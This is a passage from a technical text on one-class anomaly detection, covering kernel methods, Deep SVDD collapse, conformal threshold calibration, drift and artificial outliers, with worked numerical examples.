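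With a Gaussian kernel, the one-class SVM and SVDD are the same model. Every point has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the first sum in the SVDD dual is always 1. The problem then reduces to minimizing $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j K(x_i,x_j)$ under the same limits on the weights, which is also the dual of the one-class SVM. The kernel places all points on a sphere centered at the origin, where a plane and a ball can cut off the same cap. Without a kernel, the two methods coincide only if all inputs are first rescaled to the same length.

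Campbell and Bennett (2001) objected that the origin acts as an implicit assumption about where the outliers lie. Without a kernel, this is a serious problem because the origin's location may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as whether temperature is recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. With a Gaussian kernel, the origin's score is zero, and an input's score approaches zero as it gets farther from all the training data. The assumption is then that outliers are unlike every training example, which is more reasonable.

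Ruff and colleagues report that with this kernel, the accepted region approaches the density level set for a false-alarm rate of $\nu$ as the training set grows. The one-class SVM therefore follows the minimum-volume principle, at least with unlimited data. On a real dataset, the result depends heavily on the kernel width.

### Kernel width and ν on five points

A dataset small enough to solve by hand shows how the two settings interact. Four training points lie at the corners of a square, $(\pm1, \pm1)$, and a fifth lies far away at $(6, 0)$. The table gives the solution for three kernel widths and two values of $\nu$. It also shows whether the detector accepts two new points: the centre of the square, and $(3.5, 0)$, which lies between the square and the fifth training point.

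| Width $s$ | $\nu$ | Training points left outside | Centre of the square | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | None | Flagged | Flagged |
| 2 | 0.2 | None | Accepted | Flagged |
| 12 | 0.2 | None | Accepted | Accepted |
| 1 | 0.8 | None | Flagged | Flagged |
| 2 | 0.8 | The far point | Accepted | Flagged |
| 12 | 0.8 | The far point and the two left corners | Flagged | Flagged |

At a width of 1, the bumps around the training points barely overlap, and the detector accepts almost nothing except the training points. At a width of 2, the four bumps on the square merge, and the detector also accepts the centre. At a width of 12 and the lower $\nu$, the boundary is close to the smallest circle around all five points, and most of that circle is empty.

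Raising $\nu$ to 0.8 means the model can leave out up to four of the five points, but it leaves out none, one or three, depending on the width. With thousands of training points, the share left out is usually much closer to $\nu$, though $\nu$ is still only an upper bound on that share.

Tax and Duin show the same effects on a larger set of points in the shape of a banana, with one stray point to the side. The boundary follows every small detail of the banana at small widths and becomes a plain circle at very large ones. A low $\nu$ stretches the boundary to include the stray point. In two dimensions, as they note, a builder can pick a sensible pair of settings by looking at the plots, but this isn't possible with the 640 numbers of an audio clip.

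Deciding to reject 5% of in-class inputs determines only one of the two settings. For any reasonable width, the builder can adjust $\nu$ until the detector rejects about 5%, so a curve of possible pairs meets the requirement. In the table, the three models with $\nu = 0.2$ all reject none of their training data, but they differ on both new points. Only the widest model would accept a fault in the gap.

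Tax and Duin choose the pair of settings that gives the smallest volume, which they estimate by scattering random points around the data. The share of rejected in-class inputs has to be measured on inputs that weren't used for training. Measuring it on the training points would favor a model with a width of 1, which has nearly zero volume and rejects none of those points but would reject almost every new in-class input.

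The builder could detect this failure with held-out data or by counting the support vectors. Removing a training point that isn't a support vector doesn't move the boundary, so the point stays inside. Only support vectors can end up outside when removed, so their share of the training data is a cautious estimate of the false-alarm rate. At a width of 1, all five points are support vectors, so the estimate is 100%.

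### Scores from density, neighbours and reconstruction

Many one-class models produce only a score and don't set a boundary during fitting. The common scores have simple formulas.

| Score | Formula | Main setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | $(x-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-m)$ | None, apart from the choice of a Gaussian shape |
| Kernel density | $-\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_i K(x, x_i)$ | Kernel width $s$ |
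| Nearest neighbour | Distance from $x$ to the $k$-th nearest training point | Number of neighbours $k$ |
| Reconstruction error | $\lVert x - g(e(x))\rVert^2$ | Size of the compressed version $e(x)$ |

The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean $m$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training data. It ranks inputs by their density under a fitted Gaussian, so its accepted region is always a filled ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. This suits a machine that runs in one steady way. A machine that runs at either of two speeds would have a dense cluster of healthy clips for each speed, and an ellipse covering both clusters would also include the empty space between them.

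A kernel density can follow both clouds. At $\nu = 1$, the one-class SVM must give every training point the same weight, so its sum of bumps becomes a kernel density. But Ruff and colleagues note that the sample a kernel density needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The nearest-neighbour score is also a density estimate. If the $k$-th nearest training point is at distance $r$, a ball of radius $r$ around $x$ holds $k$ of the $n$ training points, so a larger $r$ means sparser data around $x$. A small $k$ makes the score depend on a few examples, so a single mislabelled fault in the training data can make similar faults look normal. With a large $k$, the detector may flag a small but genuine group within the class, such as ten clips from a rarely used speed, because each of those clips has only nine close neighbours.

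Reconstruction methods compress the input with an encoder $e$, rebuild it with a decoder $g$ and score the difference, as the DCASE autoencoder does. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this without a neural network. It keeps the few directions in which the training data vary most, and the score is the squared length of the part of the input that it discards. This works if the in-class data lie close to a flat sheet and the outliers lie off it. An outlier on the sheet scores zero, however far it is from the in-class data.

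PCA also shows that in-class error can be useless for choosing a setting. Each added direction lowers the reconstruction error of every input, including held-out in-class inputs and outliers, or leaves it unchanged. A builder who picks the number of directions with the lowest held-out error will therefore keep them all, and the model will reconstruct every input perfectly and accept it.

Steinwart and colleagues compared some of these models on 16 months of one computer's outgoing network traffic, divided into one-hour windows. They used a uniform reference distribution over the 12 features. At nearly all levels $\rho$, a mixture of several Gaussians and their own support vector machine, which learned to separate the traffic from uniform random points, both had a much lower error $R$ than the one-class SVM or a single Gaussian. They acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class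 SVM, which doesn't use a reference distribution. The comparison also included no known intrusions, so a lower error means only that a model enclosed the normal traffic in less space for a given false-alarm rate. It would mean better detection only if intrusions were spread evenly over the feature space.

### Deep SVDD and its collapse

Kernels compare inputs by a fixed formula, which works badly on raw images or sound. Two photographs of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel. Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a neural network $\phi_\omega$ that learns its own features, where $\omega$ stands for the network's weights. In the simpler of the two versions that Ruff and colleagues describe, training pulls the features of all in-class examples towards a centre $c$:

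$$\min_{\omega}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\phi_\omega(x_i) - c\|^2 + \text{regularization}.$$

The anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance from $c$. Ideally, the network learns what the in-class examples have in common, so that inputs without those features are further from $c$.

But the network can reach a loss of zero without learning anything about the class, by outputting $c$ for every input. Every outlier then gets a score of zero too. This is called collapse. The regularization term is meant to prevent it, but the usual kind, which penalizes large weights, may instead encourage it by favoring networks whose output doesn't depend on the input.

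A network with one input and one output illustrates the problem. Let $\phi(x) = wx + v$ and $c = 1$, and let the in-class examples be 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Setting $w = 0$ and $v = 1$ gives a loss of zero, but an outlier at 3 also scores zero. If the builder removes the constant $v$, the loss is lowest at $w \approx 0.993$, where it is about 0.007. The outlier now scores about 3.9, hundreds of times the average in-class score. This network is the better detector, but its loss is higher than the collapsed network's, and it would also be higher on held-out in-class data.

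Removing such constants is an example of what Ruff and colleagues call architectural constraints. They list other remedies, such as:

- making the network reconstruct its input as well, so that it can't throw all the information away
- keeping the features of a network trained on another task and not changing them
- penalizing features that vary too little between examples
- training on some negative examples, either real or generated.

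Each remedy rules out the constant output, but a network may still discard the feature that would reveal a fault. If all healthy clips have the same faint high-pitched tone, a network can pull them together with the same loss whether it learns to expect the tone or ignores high frequencies.

SVDD with a fixed kernel can't collapse like this, because the kernel determines where each point lies before SVDD looks for a ball, whereas Deep SVDD can shrink the ball by moving the points. A small volume is therefore evidence of a tight description only if the space wasn't itself chosen to make the volume small.

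### Volume depends on the coordinates

Even without a neural network, density depends on how the data are represented, as the decibel example in the previous section showed. If a builder replaces a measurement $x$ with $z = f(x)$, where $f$ is invertible, no information is lost, but the density falls where $f$ stretches the scale and rises where $f$ squeezes it:

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

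Suppose one engineer measures only the amplitude of a machine's hum. When the machine is healthy, the amplitude lies between 0 and 1, and the share of clips with an amplitude below $x$ is $x^{1.5}$. Another engineer records the same hum as power, which is proportional to the square of the amplitude. Both want to flag the 5% of healthy clips with the lowest density.

| Measurement | Density of healthy clips | Flagged clips |
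|---|---|---|
| Amplitude, $x$ | $1.5\sqrt{x}$, rising | The quietest, with amplitude below 0.136 |
| $x^{1.5}$ | 1 everywhere | No clip stands out |
| Power, $x^2$ | $0.75/\sqrt{x}$, falling | The loudest, with amplitude above 0.966 |

Each engineer has correctly found the smallest region that holds 95% of the healthy clips, so both detectors have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% on healthy clips. Both also flag any amplitude above 1, which no healthy machine reaches. But only the first engineer's detector flags a failing motor that has almost gone silent, and only the second's flags a machine humming at an amplitude of 0.98.

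The middle row illustrates a general result. Le Lan and Dinh use a known construction that makes practically any distribution uniform through an invertible change of coordinates, in any number of dimensions. Every input then has the same density, so density can't rank them. They also show that a suitable change of coordinates can give the points any ranking, including the reverse of the original, and that altering a single coordinate is enough. The densities in these examples are exact, so more data or a better density model wouldn't help.

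Le Lan and Dinh contrast this with ordinary classification. Relabeling every photograph's pixels by an invertible rule doesn't change which photographs show apples, so with unlimited data a good classifier should give the same answers as before. They propose that anomaly detection should be held to the same standard, which density-based methods don't meet.

Nobody would choose the strangest of these coordinate changes, which exist only to mislead a detector. But an engineer might pick either amplitude or power without much thought, since both are ordinary measurements. Le Lan and Dinh observe that builders rarely justify their choice of representation.

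A better reply is that choosing features means assuming where outliers lie, and the framework of Steinwart and colleagues makes that assumption explicit. If outliers are spread evenly over power, their density over amplitude $x$ is $2x$, so loud ones are more common than quiet ones. The two engineers therefore disagree about how loud faults tend to be, although neither may have noticed. If they agree on a reference distribution and convert it along with the data, the factor $|f'(x)|$ divides both densities and cancels in the ratio $h$, so they will flag the same clips whichever measurement they use. A detector can therefore meet the standard that Le Lan and Dinh propose, but only if its builder states where outliers are expected.

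Distance-based methods are even more sensitive. Switching one measurement from metres to millimetres multiplies the true density by a constant, so the ranking of inputs by density stays the same. But it also makes differences in that measurement a thousand times larger, and these may outweigh differences in all the others in a Gaussian kernel or a nearest-neighbour score. Builders usually avoid this by rescaling the measurements to similar ranges, which amounts to assuming that they all matter about equally.

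For images, the choice of features can decide whether the task is possible. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to other cats. A compact region of pixel space that includes this cat may well include the dog. Features such as whiskers and slit pupils would separate them, but only someone who already expected the outliers to be other animals would choose these features. If the outliers were damaged photographs of cats, the same features might not capture the damage.

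Steinwart and colleagues similarly distinguish two uses of their method. If "anomaly" means an input that is rare relative to $\mu$, the builder's choice of $\mu$ and $\rho$ can't be wrong, because it defines what counts as an anomaly. When the aim is to catch intrusions, however, the choice is a guess about intruders, and a detector with nearly the lowest possible error against $\mu$ may still perform very poorly at detecting them.

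## Setting the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate

Conformal calibration is a way to set the false-alarm rate of any model from in-class data. Unlike the curve in the DCASE example system, it assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Split the in-class data into a training set and a calibration set.
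2. Fit the model to the training set and make no further changes to it.
3. Compute the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of the $n$ calibration examples.
4. Compute the conformal p-value of each new input, where $s$ is the input's score:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores } s_i \ge s}{n+1}$$

5. Flag the input if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen false-alarm rate.

Suppose the calibration set has 999 healthy clips, and 30 of them score at least as high as a new clip. The new clip's p-value is 31/1,000, or 3.1%, so the detector flags it at a target false-alarm rate of 5% but not at 1%. Comparing the p-value to the target is the same as using a fixed score threshold. At a 5% target, the detector flags every clip that scores above the 50th-highest calibration score.

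### Why this works for any model

The only assumption is that the calibration scores and the score of a new in-class input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give a short proof. Let $R$ be the new input's rank from the top, so that $R=1$ means it has the highest score. Without ties, the p-value is $R/(n+1)$, and exchangeability makes every rank from 1 to $n+1$ equally likely. Therefore

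$$P(p \le \alpha) = P\big(R \le (n+1)\alpha\big) = \frac{\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Ties can only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds. The proof makes no assumptions about the model or the shape of the score distribution.

### How many calibration examples are enough

The bound holds on average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. A particular set may happen to contain too few high scores, which sets the threshold too low. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that a company with one expensive dataset may not be satisfied with a bound that holds on average over other people's datasets.

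The realised false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets. Suppose the threshold is the $\ell$-th highest of $n$ randomly drawn in-class scores, where $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$ and $\alpha$ is the target rate. The realised rate is the share of the in-class distribution above this threshold, and if there are no ties, it follows a $\text{Beta}(\ell,\, n+1-\ell)$ distribution. For 999 calibration points and a 5% target, this is Beta(50, 950), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%, and nearly half give a rate above 5%.

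| Calibration points | Standard deviation at a 5% target | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 points | 1.0 points | No input can be flagged |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 9,999 | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration points. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the standard deviation of the actual false-alarm rate across calibration sets is about as large as the target. About one calibration set in seven gives more than twice the intended rate.

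A builder who wants more certainty that the false-alarm rate stays below its target can raise the threshold. With 999 calibration points, using the 41st-highest score instead of the 50th keeps the rate below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues derive a correction that holds for all target rates at once. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 2.5% to 3.8% and the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to about 0.46%. The detector then flags fewer in-class inputs, but also fewer outliers.

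The number of false alarms depends on how often inputs arrive. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a 0.1% target on data sampled every ten seconds gives about one false alarm every three hours.

### Training scores, ν and "contamination"

Training scores are not exchangeable with scores on new inputs. The extreme case is a nearest-neighbour detector that doesn't exclude each training point from its own search. Every training point is then its own nearest neighbour and scores zero, so the threshold is zero and the detector flags every new input that isn't an exact copy of a training example. Using the calibration set to choose between models causes a milder version of the same problem.

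With only 200 in-class examples, a builder may not want to set any aside for calibration. They can instead fit ten models, each to a different nine tenths of the data, and score every example with the model that wasn't trained on it. Hennhöfer and colleagues include this and similar methods in their software, but warn that the guarantees are weaker than for a simple split. They also list detectors for which calibration doesn't work, such as COPOD and ECOD, because these don't apply a fixed scoring function after training.

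Many packages have a setting that looks like a target false-alarm rate. In the one-class SVM, $\nu$ limits the share of training points left outside the boundary. Several detectors in scikit-learn, a Python library, have a "contamination" setting, which places the threshold so that the model flags that share of its training points. The setting is named for the share of outliers in the training data, but it has to be positive even if there are none. SAS's *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning Method for Local Outlier Factor* (2019) notes that users with clean data must choose an arbitrary small value.

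Neither setting fixes the false-alarm rate on new inputs, because both are based on counts of training points. A builder can keep the fitted model, ignore its built-in threshold and calibrate its raw scores on held-out data.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even a detector that randomly flags inputs at the chosen rate satisfies the false-alarm guarantee. Hennhöfer and colleagues make the milder point that a weak model's p-values can be valid but uninformative.

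Lowering the target false-alarm rate reduces the detection rate by an amount that depends on the outliers. Suppose in-class scores follow a standard normal distribution, and outlier scores have the same shape but a higher mean.

| Mean score of outliers | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as in-class) | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
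| 6 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% loses almost no detections in the last row, but about half of them in the row above it. The calibration set is the same in all four rows, so the builder can't use it to determine which row applies.

A p-value of 3% means that about 3% of healthy clips would score at least as high as this one. It is not the chance that the clip is healthy, which also depends on the base rate and on how outliers score. Some methods use these p-values to limit the share of false alarms among all alarms, which is different from limiting the share of healthy clips that trigger an alarm.

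### Groups within the class

A detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% can have a much higher rate on some kinds of normal input than on others. Suppose 90% of healthy clips come from a machine running slowly and 10% from the same machine running fast. A detector that flags none of the slow clips and half of the fast ones has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. Similarly, a text monitor calibrated mostly on English might flag harmless Swahili much more often than harmless English.

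Calibrating each group separately, known as Mondrian calibration, fixes this. Araz and Spannowsky illustrate it with artificial data in six groups, where the average p-value of in-class inputs should be 0.5 in each group. With a single calibration set for all groups, the averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.66, although the p-values looked correct when pooled. With separate calibration, the average was 0.5 in every group.

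The builder has to define the groups before looking at the scores, and each group needs enough calibration data. Even if a DCASE entrant used all ten clips from a machine's changed conditions for calibration, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/11, or 9.1%. At a 5% target, the detector could never flag a clip from those conditions, even if the machine was broken.

### Drift and weighted calibration

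Exchangeability also fails when in-class data change between calibration and use. Araz and Spannowsky measured this in simulated particle collisions. Physicists look for a new particle within a range of masses, and can calibrate a detector on collisions at neighbouring masses, where the particle should hardly ever appear. But the features used to compute the score vary with mass, so ordinary collisions inside the range scored slightly higher than those outside. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flagged 8.7% of the ordinary collisions inside the range. The rate was the same with 100 calibration points as with 380,000, because adding points only makes the estimate of the wrong threshold more precise. Araz and Spannowsky deliberately used a score prone to this shift, so other detectors may be less affected.

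Weighted calibration counts some calibration examples more than others. Let $w(x)$ be how many times as common inputs like $x$ are now as they were in the calibration data. The p-value becomes

$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}.$$

The builder can estimate $w$ by training a classifier to distinguish the calibration data from new, unlabelled inputs. On the collision data, weighting brought the false-alarm rate back to 5.0% but made the new particle harder to detect. When 1% of the collisions in the range came from the particle, their median p-value rose from 0.049 to 0.087.

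Suppose the calibration set has 900 slow clips and 100 fast ones, but the machine now runs fast half the time. To match this mix, each slow clip gets a weight of 0.56 and each fast clip a weight of 5. By a standard formula, this weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 clips to 360. The smallest possible p-value for a fast clip rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, so the detector can no longer flag any fast clip at a 0.1% target.

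Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, found that this floor on p-values can prevent detection altogether. They tested nine datasets and aimed to keep false alarms to at most 10% of all alarms, which usually requires smaller p-values than a 10% false-alarm rate does. On five datasets, with 106 to 703 calibration examples, the standard weighted p-values produced no detections in any of 20 random splits. On one of these, a set of breast-tumour measurements, unweighted p-values detected 28% of the anomalies.

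Replacing the list of calibration scores with a smooth curve raised the detection rate on the tumour data to 35% with weighting, but lost the exact guarantee. This result needs some caution because the detector chosen most often for that dataset was COPOD, which Hennhöfer and colleagues later listed as unsuitable for calibration. Hennhöfer and Preisach also chose the detectors using labelled anomalies, which someone building a one-class detector wouldn't have.

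Weighting can correct a change in how common different in-class inputs are, but not a change in what counts as normal. It also can't help with a speed that never occurs in the calibration set, since there are no examples to weight. The new inputs used to estimate $w$ may also contain outliers. If bearings start to fail, squealing clips become more common, and the few healthy clips that squeal get more weight. Araz and Spannowsky tested this by adding up to 20% of signal collisions to the data used to estimate the weights. The false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%, so the risk is missed outliers rather than extra alarms.

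### Thresholds that follow the data

A monitor that runs for months may need continual adjustment. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, score each reading by how far it is from a forecast, and compare the error with past errors. Their method builds on a bound that holds even without exchangeability:

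$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le \alpha + \sum_{i} \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_j w_j}\, d_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th past score, between 0 and 1, and $d_i$ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence would change if that score and the new one swapped places. Under exchangeability, every $d_i$ is zero. The bound is a reason to give more weight to past readings that resemble the present one. Since the $d_i$ are usually unknown, the method learns weights that keep the p-values close to uniform over time, as they should be for in-class data.

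A slow fault also makes p-values less uniform, however, and a method that corrects for this may come to treat the fault as normal. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, works out the size of this effect for a simple adaptive threshold $q_t$:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if reading $t$ raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adaptation. Each alarm raises the threshold, and each quiet reading lowers it slightly. As long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run alarm rate is $\alpha$ for any data whatsoever.

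But the target here applies to the share of all inputs that the detector flags, not just in-class inputs. If the target is 1% and outliers rise to 5% of inputs, the detector can catch at most a fifth of the outliers in the long run.

Atarmla proves that a sudden fault that raises all scores by $\delta$ causes about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms, however long it lasts. A fault that grows by $c$ per reading raises the alarm rate to $\alpha + c/\eta$, however large it has become, unless it grows too fast for the threshold to keep up. In simulations with $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\eta = 0.05$, a jump of three standard deviations caused 60 extra alarms, after which the rate returned to 10%. A fault growing by 0.0005 standard deviations per reading raised the rate only to 11%. After 16,000 readings, such a fault reaches eight standard deviations, and a fixed threshold would flag practically every reading.

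A second detector could watch for small rises in the alarm rate. Atarmla shows that an adaptive threshold's alarm rate fluctuates much less than it would if the alarms were independent, so the second detector can be more sensitive than the usual formula suggests. In simulations where a fault raised the alarm rate by 1.2 points, a second detector that accounted for the smaller fluctuations caught the fault every time, while one that used the usual formula never did.

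Any detector that must tolerate harmless drift of up to a speed $v$ in either direction will miss some faults with speeds of up to $2v$. A fault that rises at $2v$ while harmless drift falls at $v$ produces the same readings as harmless drift that rises at $v$. This is a worst case, and a builder who knows that harmless drift rarely moves in the opposite direction to the fault may be able to catch more of these faults.

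Another option is to keep the threshold fixed and test whether the data have changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a test that keeps a running product, starting at 1 and multiplying by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ for each new p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If nothing has changed, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, though this bound is only approximate when the p-values share one fixed calibration set. An alarm could come from harmless drift or a run of faults, so someone has to investigate before recalibrating.

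### Outliers in the calibration set

Unnoticed outliers in the calibration set usually make the threshold too high. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration clips are faulty and the target false-alarm rate is 5%, so the threshold is the 50th-highest score. If about half of the faulty clips score above it, only about 25 of the 950 healthy clips do. The false-alarm rate is then about 2.6%, and the detector misses faults it would otherwise have caught. If all the faulty clips score below the threshold, the rate rises above the target, but only to about 5.3%.

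*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) compares several remedies on six image datasets. The table shows averages for a target false-alarm rate of 1% when 5% of the calibration images were outliers.

| Treatment of the calibration set | False-alarm rate | Detections, relative to no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete the highest-scoring 5% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
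| Label the 50 highest-scoring images and remove the outliers | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Label 50 random images and keep only the in-class ones | 0% | 0 |
| Remove all outliers (not feasible in practice) | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting the highest scores more than quadruples the detections, but only because it pushes the false-alarm rate above its limit. Many of the deleted images are in-class examples, and without them the threshold is too low. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for this kind of trimming, under which the false-alarm rate can exceed the target by at most the trimmed share plus the contaminated share. With 2% for each, as in that system, a 1% target guarantees only that the rate is at most 5%.

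Labelling 50 random images doesn't provide enough data, since the smallest possible p-value is then about 2%. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring images works much better because those images determine the threshold, and the rest of the calibration set can still be used. But it requires someone who can recognise an outlier by inspecting it, which may be harder for a sound recording or a bank payment than for a photograph.

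## Artificial outliers as a substitute for real ones

A builder who has no outliers can generate artificial ones, such as random points, noisy copies of the training data or edited photographs. These are also called synthetic anomalies or pseudo-outliers. The share of them that a detector accepts can substitute for the unknown acceptance rate on real outliers. The builder then has a number for each kind of error and can tune the kernel width and $\nu$ together, or choose between quite different models. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) surveys more than a dozen ways to generate such points, which differ mainly in where they place them.

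### Counting random points in a sphere

Tax and Duin scatter points evenly through the smallest sphere that encloses the training data. If a detector accepts 5% of the points, its region fills about 5% of the sphere, so the count measures the volume that one-class models try to keep small. They choose the kernel width $s$ and $\nu$ that minimize

$$\Lambda(s,\nu) = \lambda\,\frac{\text{support vectors}}{\text{training points}} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{accepted artificial outliers}}{\text{all artificial outliers}}.$$

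The share of support vectors is a cautious estimate of the false-alarm rate, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that error. Tax and Duin use $\lambda = 1/2$. In the framework of Steinwart and colleagues, this corresponds to a uniform reference distribution with $\rho = 1$, which assumes that outliers are as common as in-class inputs. Outliers are far rarer than that for most machines, but in nearly all of Tax and Duin's tests, varying $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.9 made little difference.

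Sampling evenly from a sphere in $d$ dimensions takes some care, because most of the volume lies near the surface. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a point $x$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and unit variance in every dimension. Every direction from the origin is then equally likely.
2. Compute the squared length $r^2 = \|x\|^2$, which follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom.
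3. Apply that distribution's cumulative distribution function to $r^2$. The result, $u$, is uniform between 0 and 1.
4. Compute a new length, $u^{1/d}$.
5. Rescale $x$ to the new length, multiply it by the radius of the enclosing sphere and add the sphere's centre.

Tax and Duin mistakenly print the exponent in step 4 as $2/d$ instead of $1/d$. The share of a unit ball that lies within distance $t$ of its centre is $t^d$, and only the exponent $1/d$ gives distances with that distribution. With $2/d$, too many points fall near the centre. In two dimensions, half of them would lie within half the radius, compared with a quarter in a uniform sample.

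Tax and Duin tested the method on handwritten digits by training an SVDD on 400 images of the digit three. They first used PCA to reduce each image from 1,024 pixels to about 30 numbers, and they tuned the SVDD with 100,000 artificial outliers. Of the training images, 11% became support vectors, close to the 12% of new threes (24 of 200) that the detector rejected. Some of the rejected images looked like perfectly good threes, but one was a genuine outlier, a thirteen that someone had cut out of its page wrongly. Because the test set was meant to contain only threes, the experiment couldn't measure how often the detector catches outliers.

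### Why the count fails in many dimensions

A builder can learn about the volume of the accepted region from artificial outliers only if some of them land inside it. Tax and Duin illustrate how this gets harder in higher dimensions, using in-class data that fill a cube with edges of length 1 and outliers drawn from a cube with edges of length 1.1. In ten dimensions, the larger cube has 2.6 times the volume. For 20 dimensions they give a ratio of more than 3,000, but this doesn't follow from their edge length, since $1.1^{20}$ is about 6.7. An edge length of 1.5 would give a ratio of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300.

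The problem is still serious with the corrected numbers, but its size depends on how closely the sampling region fits the data. The table gives the expected number of hits from 100,000 random points.

| Dimensions | Hits if the outer edge is 10% longer | Hits if it is 50% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38,554 | 1,734 |
| 20 | 14,864 | 30 |
| 30 | 5,731 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 7 | Practically none |

Tax and Duin draw artificial outliers from a sphere instead of a box because, in high dimensions, nearly all points drawn from a box fall in its corners. In 12 dimensions, a ball fills only 0.03% of the box that just contains it. But a sphere has a similar problem in even higher dimensions. In 160 dimensions, a ball with a radius 10% smaller than the sampling sphere's fills only about one part in 21 million of the sphere's volume.

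They could check the consequences on images made of two textures. The in-class data were small patches of one texture, and the patches of the other served as real outliers, which the tuning never used. Each patch had 256 pixels, which PCA reduced to between 10 and 160 numbers. These are the results for one image with automatic tuning:

| Dimensions and sampling region | In-class patches rejected | Artificial outliers accepted | Real outliers accepted |
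|---|---|---|---|
| 160, sphere | 4.9% | 0.0% | 41.9% |
| 35, sphere | 3.0% | 1.4% | 40.0% |
| 12, sphere | 6.5% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| 12, box | 1.6% | 0.01% | 50.7% |

In 160 dimensions, the detector accepted almost none of the artificial outliers whatever its settings. Tightening the boundary could only raise $\Lambda$, so tuning led to a very wide kernel, whose boundary was little more than a plain sphere. The sample sizes make this worse, because with 400 training patches and 100,000 artificial outliers, one extra support vector raises $\Lambda$ as much as 250 accepted artificial outliers (Tax and Duin give the figure as 2,500).

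Tax and Duin found much better settings by hand. In 35 dimensions, one of the 12 they tried rejected 15% of the in-class patches and accepted only 1.8% of the real outliers. Its two errors averaged 8.5%, against 21.5% for the automatic choice. But the manual setting's $\Lambda$ was more than three times as high, so the criterion selected the worse detector. Tax and Duin conclude that the method is feasible up to about 30 dimensions, but a later estimate for the same number of points puts the limit at 15 to 20.

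On another image, the detector failed in a way that more points wouldn't fix. The in-class texture consisted of long straws and the other texture of shorter ones, and in the feature space the short straws formed a tight cluster inside the in-class region. Reducing the volume of the accepted region helps little when the outliers lie in the most typical part of the class. The tuned detector rejected 8% of the in-class patches and accepted only 10% of the artificial outliers, but it accepted 99% of the real ones. A mixture of several Gaussians did no better.

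### Points placed next to the data

If most random points are too far from the class to be useful, the builder can place artificial outliers closer to it. Data shifting, a method by Wang and colleagues that Steinbuss and Böhm describe, moves copies of training points just outside the class. It first finds the points on the edge. With 1,000 training points, it draws an arrow of length one to each point from each of that point's 15 nearest neighbours, then adds up the point's arrows. Deep inside the class, the arrows come from all sides and largely cancel, while on the edge nearly all of them point outwards. A point counts as an edge point if at least 90% of its arrows are within a right angle of their sum.

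The method then moves a copy of each edge point in the direction of the sum, by the average distance between edge points and their neighbours. These copies are the artificial outliers, which a good detector should flag. Points around a large hole in the data are edge points too, so some copies end up in the hole. The method also moves a second set of copies the opposite way, towards denser parts of the class. A good detector should accept these as in-class inputs, so the builder uses them to measure false alarms.

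Because the copies stay close to the data, data shifting doesn't need huge numbers of them in high dimensions. But data points there become so sparse that nearly all look like edge points, including those a builder would want to call central.

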